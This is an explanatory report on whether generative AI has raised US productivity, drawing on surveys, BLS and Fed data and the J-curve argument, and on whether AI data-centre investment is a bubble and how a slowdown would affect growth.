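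Surveyed executives reported how much AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment. Subtracting the employment change from the revenue change gives a productivity gain of 0.6 percent in 2025. When asked directly about output per worker, the executives reported average gains of 1.7 percent at small firms and 2.1 percent at firms with at least 500 employees. They expected the revenue-based gain to reach 1.8 percent in 2026.

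Even the lower figure, 0.6 percent in one year, is twice what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years. They asked executives to estimate AI's effect on sales per employee, while Baslandze and colleagues calculated it from separate answers about revenue and staff. The expected gains in both surveys deserve less weight than the reported ones because firms have not yet achieved them.

Companies are not yet spending much on AI. Small firms planned to spend a median of $357 per employee in 2026 and large ones $258, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Baslandze and colleagues therefore attribute only about 15 percent of the productivity gain to capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker.

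### Why saved time may not become output

Workers do not necessarily produce more when they save time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers about how much time AI saved them on particular tasks and how their output had changed. The correlation between the two was 0.008, so workers who reported saving more time did not tend to report producing more. They can use the saved time to do more work, check their work more carefully or stop earlier. The researchers expect output to rise as people gain experience with the tools.

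Even when workers want to produce more, another step in the work can limit output. Suppose an engineering firm needs ten hours for a safety report, two for writing and eight for visiting the site and checking measurements. If AI cuts the writing time by 40 percent, the report takes 9.2 hours, a saving of 8 percent. But if a senior engineer who is already fully booked has to approve every report, the firm delivers no more reports than before.

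Faster work raises a firm's output per employee only if the firm also gains customers or reduces staff. If a call center handles 1,000 calls a day and its agents become 14 percent faster, it needs about 12 percent fewer agents. If it keeps them all and still handles 1,000 calls, output per employee does not change. Firms have mostly not cut staff. In the Yotzov survey, 89 percent of American executives said AI had not affected employment.

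Sales figures can also understate output gains. If AI lets every translation agency work twice as fast and competition halves the price of a translation, sales per employee stay flat even though each employee translates twice as much. The executive surveys would miss that gain. They can also overstate gains, because a firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival raises its own sales but not the country's output. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, gains were larger at firms that invested in AI to improve products or to reach and serve customers. Better products can raise national output, but some of the new customers probably came from competitors.

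Finally, companies may need years to reorganize their work. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central shaft. The large gains came about thirty years after the technology was invented, only once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines to suit the work. Baslandze and colleagues see a much shorter delay, since the gains executives perceived in 2025 were close to the revenue-based gains they expected for 2026.

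Industry data suggest that some of the saved time is already turning into output. Bick, Blandin and colleagues find in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that productivity has grown faster in industries where more people use AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the difference, and industries that were already improving quickly may have adopted it sooner.

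## Has AI raised productivity in the national statistics?

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, but the national statistics do not show that AI is the reason. The speed-up began before many people used generative AI at work, and productivity growth slowed in 2025 as its use spread. Surveys of workers and firms imply a gain of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in the national statistics.

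### Output per hour since the pandemic

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports labor productivity every quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of GDP and excludes farms, government, nonprofits and households. In 2026 Q3, the sector's output grew at an annualized 3.7 percent and hours worked at 0.1 percent, so productivity grew at 3.6 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which covers the BLS release of November 5. Productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

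| Period | Growth at an annual rate (%) | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 | 2017 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | November 2026 |
| 2019 Q4 to 2026 Q3 | 2.2 | November 2026 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | March 2026 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | March 2026 |
| 2025 Q4 and 2026 Q1, average | about 1.4 | November 2026 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2.1 | November 2026 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3.6 | November 2026 |

The average for 1995–2004 comes from Syverson's 2017 review, the 2024 figure from CME Group and the 2025 figure from Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The 1.4 percent is calculated from the November figures. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over four quarters and grew at 2.1 and 3.6 percent in the last two, so growth in the first two must have averaged about 1.4 percent. BLS had first estimated 2026 Q1 growth at only 0.8 percent.

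Recent productivity growth has averaged well above its 2007–2019 rate and well below its rate during the internet boom. In the spring of 2026, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* put the trend at 2.5 percent and said it could rival the late 1990s if it continued. Growth over the latest four quarters was slower than that trend.

Quarterly productivity figures are a poor guide to any trend because revisions can be large. BLS first reported growth of 2.8 percent for 2025 Q4 and cut it to 1.8 percent within the same month. BLS will probably raise its 3.6 percent figure for 2026 Q3, which uses BEA's first estimate of GDP growth (3.4 percent). BEA has since raised that estimate to 4.3 percent. If all of that revision is in the nonfarm business sector and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth would be about 4.8 percent.

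Productivity also tends to follow demand in the short run. Companies do not hire or fire for every change in sales, so output per hour rises when customers buy more and falls when they buy less. Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) attributed weaker productivity growth over the three quarters through 2026 Q2 to slower output growth. Output then surged in the third quarter while hours barely moved, which would have produced a strong productivity figure with or without AI.

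### More equipment or better use of it

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because the economy gets more out of the same equipment and skills. Economists separate these with the following formula:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + s × growth in capital per hour + contribution of skills

Here s is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the middle term is capital deepening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reported that in 2025 output grew 2.6 percent, capital 2.7 percent, and labor, including changes in skills, 1.1 percent. Capital and labor combined grew 1.7 percent, which implies that s is about 0.375. If output per hour rose 2.1 percent, hours grew about 0.5 percent. Capital deepening then added 0.375 × (2.7 − 0.5), or about 0.8 percentage points. TFP added 0.8 points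 and skills about 0.4, so the three add up to the 2.1 percent growth in output per hour, except for rounding.

Data centers can raise the capital deepening term without raising TFP. Suppose companies install $250 billion more servers in a year than wear out. Servers become obsolete quickly, so each dollar invested might have to earn about 30 cents a year to pay for itself. The new servers should therefore produce about $75 billion a year, or 0.24 percent of a $31.5 trillion economy.

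- If output rises by exactly $75 billion and hours do not change, labor productivity rises 0.24 percent. TFP stays the same, because output grew by as much as the extra capital should normally produce.
- If the servers sit idle, labor productivity does not change. BLS still counts them as capital, so TFP falls by 0.24 percent.
- TFP rises only if the servers produce more than $75 billion.

FRED Blog's *Artificial intelligence and aggregate productivity* likewise expects data centers to raise labor productivity but calls their effect on TFP uncertain.

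*Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), from the Australian fund manager GSFM, makes the more skeptical argument that the building boom itself inflates the productivity figures, because AI investment raises output while requiring little labor. But imported servers, the largest cost, add nothing to US output when companies buy them, and constructing the buildings takes a lot of labor. The argument works better for software and chip design, where a few highly paid people produce a great deal of value. The effect on measured productivity is probably small.

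### TFP has not sped up

If AI were already making the economy more efficient, total factor productivity (TFP) would probably be growing faster. The San Francisco Fed publishes a TFP series adjusted for utilization, or how intensively companies use their workers and machines, which removes much of the short-run effect of demand. The St. Louis Fed reports that this series has grown 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT came out, slightly less than its historical average of 1.23 percent. Over the four quarters to 2025 Q4, it grew only 0.32 percent.

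BLS does not adjust for utilization, and it compares whole years, so its figures are higher. They show the same slowdown, with TFP growth falling from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025.

The gains in 2025 were also narrow. On November 20, 2026, BLS reported that TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, according to the BLS *Productivity News Releases*. The difference in the number of industries covered is too small to explain the drop from 62 to 37 percent. Tariffs and the rush to import goods before they took effect may have distorted the 2025 results, particularly in wholesale trade, which handles many imports.

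The industry figures count purchased goods and services as inputs, along with capital and labor. A bank's AI subscription is one of these inputs, so the bank's TFP rises only if the subscription produces more than it costs. TFP fell in most industries in 2025, so any gains AI gave individual workers were apparently too small to prevent the decline.

### The argument that AI is already visible

Some economists saw signs of AI's effect in the strong productivity figures of 2025. After BLS reported growth of 4.9 percent for the third quarter, the consultancy Capital Economics wrote that the AI boom seemed to be bringing lasting benefits "well beyond just the value of investment in data centres." It compared US productivity growth with the rate of about 1 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic and with weaker growth in other rich countries. Morgan Stanley's economists considered the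 causes of the surge an open question, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The 4.9% mystery*.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Productivity grew 1.9 percent over the year to 2025 Q3, nearly twice Capital Economics' baseline of 1 percent but only 0.4 points above the 1.5 percent that BLS gives for 2007–2019. The BLS period is longer and includes the 2008–09 recession, when companies raised productivity by cutting hours even faster than output. Comparing the US with other countries doesn't clearly point to AI either, since European companies can buy the same chatbots, although fewer of their workers may use them.

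Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, made the best-known version of the argument in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. BLS had just lowered its estimate of 2025 job growth by about 400,000, while GDP still appeared to be growing fast, at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter. If fewer workers had produced the same output, productivity had to be higher. Brynjolfsson calculated that it had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He suggested that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

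Later data weakened the argument. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), showed productivity up 2.8 percent between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, close to Brynjolfsson's figure. But BLS lowered this to 2.5 percent later in March, and average productivity in 2025 was 2.1 percent higher than in 2024. Fourth-quarter GDP growth was 0.5 percent, which the September revision lowered to 0.2 percent. The government shutdown explains part of the shortfall, but it most directly affected government output, which the productivity figures exclude. Nonfarm business output still grew only 1.5 percent that quarter.

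The bigger problem is that productivity growth picked up before many people were using generative AI. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release, and puts average growth since then at 2.7 percent a year. Even in late 2024, the time workers reported saving with generative AI was less than 2 percent of all working hours, and the share must have been much lower in 2023. AI cannot have started the acceleration, although it may have helped prolong it. Productivity growth then fell from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.1 percent in 2025, even though many more people were using AI.

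### Other reasons productivity may have grown

The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, thinks the trend points to a lasting change in the economy. It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with greater efficiency and better matching of workers to jobs. *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), from the Canadian bank BMO, also credits several forces and says investors and employers are still waiting for a surge caused by AI.

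New businesses are one possible explanation for the acceleration in productivity in 2023. The Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023. Young companies often bring in new methods and take workers from less productive companies, but most need a few years to grow, so a wave of new businesses that began in 2020 would fit the timing better than AI does. Nobody has shown how much of the acceleration these businesses explain, and many of the applications never led to a company with employees.

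In 2026, economists most often attributed productivity growth to weak hiring. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that the labor force was growing slowly, which slowed growth in total hours, while output kept rising. This describes the productivity figures more than it explains them, because a company that stops hiring would normally stop expanding too, unless it found a way to produce more with the staff it has.

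This could happen without AI in several ways. Existing staff may work harder, though they can't keep that up for long. Companies that hire few beginners also have a more experienced workforce, which raises average output per hour. And with fewer total hours worked on the same machines, there is more capital per hour, which is called capital deepening. However, Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo told Marketplace that a frozen job market probably holds productivity back, since fewer people move to jobs that suit them better.

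AI could also be a cause of the weak hiring. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that companies using AI have hired fewer young workers rather than laying people off. If so, part of the weak hiring is an effect of AI and not a rival explanation, but the national figures for output and hours don't separate that part from the rest.

Errors in counting jobs could make productivity look higher than it is. BLS estimates employment from a monthly survey of employers and once a year adjusts the result to match unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs. The Productivity Institute points out that companies can include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give BLS but tend to leave them out of the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The yearly adjustment may therefore remove actual workers from the employment estimate while their output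 stays in GDP, which would make output per hour look higher.

A constant undercount would not affect growth, but the institute thinks the undercount may have grown in 2024 and 2025. The revision Brynjolfsson cited removed about 400,000 jobs, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 159 million on US payrolls. Even if all those jobs existed, removing them would have added only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth in 2025. That is too little to explain the acceleration, but as large as the AI effect economists are looking for.

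### Industries more and less exposed to AI

Comparing industries avoids some of these problems, because a nationwide boom or slump affects most industries. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could help with. Information, finance, and professional and business services have high exposure. Manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, education and health care have medium exposure, and construction, utilities, transportation, and leisure and hospitality have low exposure. They tracked the change in real value added per hour for each group.

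Productivity grew fastest in the high-exposure group, but that was also true before generative AI existed, and all three groups have roughly kept to their earlier trends. Soto and colleagues conclude that the gains from experiments on individual workers are not yet adding up to a gain for the economy. They would treat a widening gap between the groups as early evidence of an economy-wide gain.

Earlier trends may also account for the faster productivity growth that Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in industries where more people use AI.

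The comparison could still miss a real effect. The groups are broad, and professional and business services includes both a law firm that uses AI all day and a cleaning contractor. The benefit can also appear in another industry. If a software company passes on its savings and statisticians miss the price cut, its customers may look more productive instead.

Recent industry results don't suggest a productivity surge in the group most exposed to AI. Wholesale trade, which is in the middle exposure group, led TFP growth in 2025, and its labor productivity rose 4.4 percent. Labor productivity in retail, which is also in the middle group, rose 2.9 percent.

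### The productivity J-curve

Economists who expect large gains from AI have an explanation for why the statistics do not show them yet. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a major new technology requires a lot of investment that the national accounts do not record, such as retraining staff and redesigning their work. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, so a chart of the error looks like the letter J.

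Suppose an insurance company has 100 employees and sells $20 million of services a year. It takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to clean up its records and redesign claims handling around AI. Sales drop to $18 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls 10 percent. But the ten employees have produced a better way of handling claims, worth about $2 million, and counting it would leave output at $20 million.

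The next year the ten return to their usual work, and the new process raises sales to $21 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 17 percent. Sales are only 5 percent higher than the $20 million the company sold before the project, and part of that gain is a return on the $2 million investment. Statisticians who don't count the investment will attribute the whole 5 percent to TFP.

For the whole economy, the error works roughly like this:

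measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − a × g + b × k

Unrecorded investment makes measured growth in total factor productivity (TFP) too low by its share of output times its growth rate. The capital it builds up makes measured growth too high by the share of income that capital earns times the capital's growth rate. Early on, a company has little of this capital, so the first error is larger. If unrecorded investment is 0.5 percent of output and grows 60 percent in a year, measured TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points too low. Later, investment levels off and the first error disappears. If the accumulated capital then earns 2 percent of income and grows 15 percent a year, measured TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points too high.

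Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to earlier computer technology. When they counted the unrecorded investment that accompanied hardware and software, the level of TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures. They inferred the size of that investment from stock prices, reasoning that shareholders pay for assets that do not appear in a company's accounts, so the estimate is too high if shareholders were too optimistic.

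The same thing could be happening with AI. BEA already counts software and research that companies produce for themselves, so the uncounted investment is mainly training and reorganization. If American workers now spend 1 percent of their hours learning AI tools and changing how they work, and spent none before 2023, measured productivity would be about 1 percent lower than otherwise. That would have reduced annual growth by about 0.3 points since ChatGPT came out, enough to cancel most of the gain that workers report. But nobody has measured these hours, and the small AI budgets that finance executives reported for 2026 do not suggest a huge effort.

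Weak productivity figures cannot refute the J-curve theory, because its supporters can always say that the benefits are still to come. Companies that reorganized early would provide more useful evidence. Once their spending on training and redesign levels off, their measured productivity should rise faster than that of similar companies that did less. If it hasn't done so after several years, the J-curve is the wrong explanation for AI. Under the theory, productivity at heavy users of AI should also fall below its earlier trend at first, unless direct gains from AI offset the cost. Productivity in the high-exposure industries in the Federal Reserve comparison has stayed on trend.

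If the harvest had begun, as Brynjolfsson claimed, it should also have raised measured TFP growth, because unrecorded capital inflates TFP in that phase. Instead, TFP growth slowed in 2025 on both the BLS and the San Francisco Fed measures.

### How large an effect could go unnoticed

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a sizable AI effect could be present without standing out. Between 2007 and 2019, annual growth had a standard deviation of about one percentage point, which means that it was usually within a point of its average. To see whether growth since ChatGPT differs from growth in those years by more than chance would produce, an economist can compare the gap between the two averages with this margin:

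margin = 2 × σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here σ is the standard deviation, n is the number of years since ChatGPT came out and m is the number of years in the earlier period. With σ = 1, n = 3.5 and m = 12, the margin is about 1.2 points, so this test would not reliably detect it if AI had raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year. The improvement since 2019, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, is also within the margin for that period, which is just under one point. The test is rough because it treats each year as independent and ignores everything else that changed.

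AI's effect on productivity becomes easier to detect only slowly as more data accumulate. Even if economists knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, they would need about 25 years of data to detect an effect of 0.4 percentage points a year, and 400 years to detect an effect of 0.1 points.

Comparing industries is a more sensitive test, but probably still not sensitive enough to detect the gains workers report. Workers in information services report saving 2.6 percent of their hours with AI, and those in leisure and other services 0.6 percent. Multiplying the difference by labor's 57 percent share of costs gives a productivity gap of about 1.1 percent over three and a half years, or about 0.3 points a year. Few people could see a gap that small on a chart of industry trends. The Federal Reserve comparison is strong evidence against a gain of several points a year in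 the most exposed industries, but it is consistent with the time savings workers have reported so far.

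## Is the spending a bubble, and what would that mean for growth?

AI spending may be a bubble. If it bursts, the growth that the spending has already added to GDP would remain, but future growth would suffer because companies that no longer expected a profit would stop building. Even without a crash, the boost to growth will fade once spending stops rising.

### What counts as a bubble

A bubble is investment, or a rise in share prices, that reasonably expected returns cannot justify. Suppose a company pays $4.5 million to put a rack of AI servers into service, expects the rack to last four years, and could earn 10 percent a year on its money elsewhere. If it can reasonably expect the rack to earn $1.6 million a year after running costs, those earnings are worth about $5.1 million today, and the purchase makes sense. If it can reasonably expect only $1.2 million a year, the earnings are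 worth $3.8 million, less than the rack's price. A bubble grows when companies make such purchases anyway because others are making them.

An investment that loses money is not necessarily a bubble, since a sensible investment can fail. Overpriced shares and wasteful investment can also occur separately. For example, a cloud company's shares can be overpriced even when its data centers are well worth building.

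Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote in *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* (June 2026) that the value of AI companies rests entirely on the promise of higher profit margins in the "S&P 493." These are the companies in the S&P 500 share index other than the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla).

### Empty data centers still count in GDP

GDP includes a new data center at its cost, regardless of what it later earns. If a developer in Texas pays American companies $500 million for a building, power equipment and cooling, GDP rises by $500 million while they do the work. If no customer ever rents the place, the developer may go bankrupt and its lenders may lose their money. The write-down lowers the developer's reported profit, but BEA does not subtract the $500 million from GDP. Later GDP is lower than it would be if the data center had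 customers, because an empty one sells nothing.

Net domestic product (NDP) is a better guide than GDP to whether the money was well spent. It equals GDP minus depreciation, the value that buildings, equipment and software lose in a year as they wear out or become obsolete. Depreciation matters a great deal for AI because servers lose value much faster than buildings.

Buying an imported $3 million server adds nothing to GDP, because the import cancels out the investment. The table shows what the server then adds in each year of its life, in millions of dollars, if it earns $0.9 million a year after running costs from customers whose payments count in GDP.

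| Server's life | Added to GDP | Depreciation | Added to NDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 years | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 years | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 4 years, but idle | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus depreciation, so a server with a short life adds much less to NDP than to GDP, and an idle one reduces NDP. But BEA estimates depreciation from standard assumptions about each type of equipment, so NDP would also look too high if AI chips became obsolete sooner than BEA assumes.

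Carpinelli and colleagues expect the same gap for the economy as a whole. Data centers can have a large effect on gross income, but because they need frequent replacement, their long-run effect on net income is much smaller.

Alphabet's spending gives a rough idea of how much AI investment depreciates each year. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, according to remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The other 35 percent went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If the data centers last 20 years on average, a year's purchases lose about 13 percent of their cost annually. Applied to the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026, that is about $73 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of GDP. If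 servers lasted four years instead of six, it would be about $105 billion, or 0.3 percent. Extra depreciation of that size would cancel much of the 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points that AI investment added to growth in 2025, until sales from the new data centers make up for it.

### The case that it is a bubble

Spending has run far ahead of revenue. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Without Meta, which sells little computing to others, the companies spent about $175 billion that quarter, while their cloud businesses took in about $110 billion, much of it for services unrelated to AI. Amazon's spending also covers robots and satellites, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

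The spending is also using up the companies' cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over twelve-month periods ending a year apart. In the third quarter, it was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Alphabet's figure also reflects a $5.2 billion European Union fine. S&P Global Ratings expects these four companies plus Oracle and SpaceX, as a group, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

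Companies that spend more cash than they generate have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Some of Microsoft's rivals are turning more heavily to capital markets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) lists among its related news a proposed $40.2 billion asset-backed financing for SpaceX's AI expansion.

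Other obligations do not show up as debt. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Meta is paying for 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. If demand disappoints, such contracts will keep companies spending on data centers for a while and make the eventual losses larger.

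Some suppliers also finance their own customers. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends $8 billion of it renting the company's servers. The cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue that looks like evidence of demand but came from its own investment. This works if the lab's paying customers eventually cover the rent. If they do not, the cloud company loses both its investment and its customer. Chipmakers now do this too. In November, Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, urged caution about Nvidia's funding of AI start-ups, according to EconoTimes.

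Critics of the boom also suspect that companies spread the cost of chips over too many years. Newer chips make old ones obsolete, and heat from constant use may make chips fail sooner. Alphabet spent about $33 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter, assuming nearly all its spending went to technical infrastructure. Depreciation on that would be $5.6 billion a year over six years, or $11 billion a year over three. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that if companies understate how fast chips lose value, reported profits and share prices can be too high for a time and then correct abruptly.

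### Slok's finding of no payoff

Slok looked at the companies that buy AI rather than those that sell it. On October 24, 2026, he wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside technology. Apollo has no obvious interest in a pessimistic conclusion, since it is one of the firms leading SpaceX's proposed financing.

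Slok found that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at the Magnificent 7 and flat in the rest of the S&P 500 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). He added that ordinary companies are starting to treat AI as a cost to keep down, while start-ups backed by venture capital spend more and more on it. In August, in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026), he had found margins near 6 percent in consumer staples, near 8 percent in consumer discretionary goods, and at half their 2015 level in health care.

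Profit margins can stay flat even when AI makes companies more productive. A company that spends a quarter of its revenue on wages and needs 2 percent fewer hours because of AI gains at most half a percentage point of margin, which tariffs or energy prices can offset. Competition can also force companies to pass the gain to customers through lower prices, which leaves margins flat even though the economy produces more. And a company may have to keep paying for AI just to match its rivals.

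Slok's finding matters more for investors than for growth. AI companies cannot raise prices very far if their customers do not profit from using the product. But Slok's "zero" refers to company profits, and surveys of workers and executives imply small productivity gains that might not show up in those profits.

### The case that it is not

Most bubbles leave unused capacity, and so far the new data centers are full. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft did lower its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, but because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed it, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious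 view after disappointing 3Q results*. Executives have every reason to talk this way, but their sales figures agree:

| Cloud business, 2026 Q3 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth over a year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 46.0 | 39 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103 |

Amazon (2026) called its cloud growth the fastest in nearly five years. Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Part of that increase came from selling Google's own AI chips, a less dependable source of income than renting out computing. Microsoft also had $677 billion of signed contracts it had not yet fulfilled, 73 percent more than a year earlier, Yicai reports.

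The most optimistic figure comes from Carpinelli and colleagues, who estimate that a modern AI data center pays for itself in about one year. They compare the cost of their $4.5 million rack with the rents that cloud companies listed in October 2025. At the lowest list price, $6.6 million a year, and after $0.2 million of running costs, the rack would recover its cost in about eight months. They settle on roughly a year, with a considerable margin of error, because the calculation leaves out several things:

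- customers on long contracts get discounts
- some chips break down or sit idle
- the cloud company has to pay for management and for the software that rents out the machines
- charges for storage and networking bring in extra revenue

The result is sensitive to these assumptions. The next table starts from the $6.6 million list price, with assumptions that become steadily less favorable. The discounts, idle time and price declines are illustrations, not estimates.

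| Assumption | Earnings in first year ($ million) | Time to recover $4.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| List price, always rented | 6.4 | 0.7 years |
| Half the list price, always rented | 3.1 | 1.5 years |
| Half the list price, rented 80 percent of the time | 2.4 | 1.8 years |
| Same, with rents falling 30 percent a year | 2.4 | 2.4 years |
| Half the list price, rented 50 percent of the time, rents falling 30 percent a year | 1.5 | Not within six years |

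A data center can still pay off well before its chips are obsolete if it has to offer a big discount or sits idle some of the time. But it cannot pay off if heavy discounts, a half-empty building and falling rents come at once, as they probably would in an overbuilt industry.

Amazon's results suggest that actual payback takes longer than a year. AWS was investing at an annual rate of about $101 billion in the third quarter of 2025, judging from the growth rate Fitzgerald reports. A year later, its annual revenue was about $52 billion higher. At that pace, the added revenue would take about two years to match the spending, before subtracting the cost of electricity and staff. That is well short of six years, though the comparison is crude because some of the 2025 money went into sites that had not yet opened and some of the new revenue came from older services.

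Demand could also outgrow the data centers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that after demand grows about 1,000 percent a year for two years, nobody can forecast the next year with useful precision. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that building too little is risky because a company short of computing would have to slow its service or raise prices, and could lose users to competitors. They expect that building too much would hurt independent AI labs more than conglomerates with other sources of income.

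Goldman's economists also expect AI investment to pay off in higher productivity and profits. Hatzius added that one way it would do so is by disrupting the labor market, which hurts the economy at first, according to Lichtenberg.

The evidence so far suggests that the data centers already running are not a bubble, since customers are paying for them. It is much weaker evidence about the next trillion dollars of spending or about share prices, which both depend on AI becoming profitable for companies that have not yet profited from it.

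### How a slowdown lowers growth without a crash

Since AI investment adds to growth only while it rises, its gross contribution in a given year is

contribution = 100 × (I₁ − I₀) / Y₀

where I₀ and I₁ are AI investment in the previous year and the current one, and Y₀ is the previous year's GDP, all at constant prices. Suppose GDP starts at 100 and grows 2 percent a year whatever happens to AI. AI investment rises from 2.0 to 2.6 percent of GDP, stays at 2.6 percent for a year and then drops back to 2.0. The last column assumes that 30 percent of the money buys American output, about the share in the server rack example.

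| Year | AI investment (% of GDP) | AI investment | Gross contribution (points) | After subtracting imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | | |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.71 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.12 | −0.56 | −0.17 |

In year 2, companies spend more on AI than ever and none has gone bankrupt, but AI's gross contribution to growth still falls from about 0.6 percentage points to almost nothing. A commentator who had credited AI with a third of growth would now have to credit it with almost none.

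Amazon shows how hard it is to sustain the contribution to growth. It plans to raise its capital spending by $92 billion, from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. An equal increase in 2027 would require spending $312 billion. Jassy has promised "meaningfully more" in 2027 but hasn't given a figure.

Falling imports would offset part of the effect of a spending cut on GDP. If companies canceled $100 billion of data centers, and $70 billion of that would have gone to foreign-made equipment, investment would fall by $100 billion, imports by $70 billion and GDP by $30 billion. Factories in Taiwan and Mexico would lose most of the orders. Subtracting imports also makes AI's contribution to growth small during the boom, so an economist who accepts a low estimate for 2025 should also expect a mild direct effect from a bust.

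Falling imports would offset only part of the damage if AI spending collapsed. Electricians, builders and American makers of power equipment would lose work, and Nvidia would earn less from designing chips. Shareholders with smaller portfolios would also cut their spending, which lower imports would not offset. Losses at banks and other lenders could spread the damage further, depending on how much of the AI spending they had financed.

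### When Goldman expects the peak

In October, Goldman's Hatzius predicted that the boost would peak in late 2026 or early 2027, and said this had been the forecast even before worries about the boom grew, Lichtenberg reports. Another reason for weaker capital spending is the fading effect of a 2025 tax change that lets companies write off equipment immediately.

In its November outlook, the bank estimated global AI investment at $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027. According to EconoTimes, it expected AI investment's share of GDP to rise fastest, year over year, in the first half of 2027. As the table above shows, the effect on growth depends on the change in that share, so spending can keep setting records long after its effect on growth has peaked.

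Goldman's US forecast has the same implication. The figures in Reuters imply that annualized spending will rise by about 1.3 points, from about 2.7 percent of GDP at the end of 2026 to nearly 4 percent a year later. If spending then held steady at 4 percent of GDP in 2028, the gross contribution would drop by more than a percentage point, although Goldman counts only 0.2 to 0.6 points of the 2027 contribution toward US growth.

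### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

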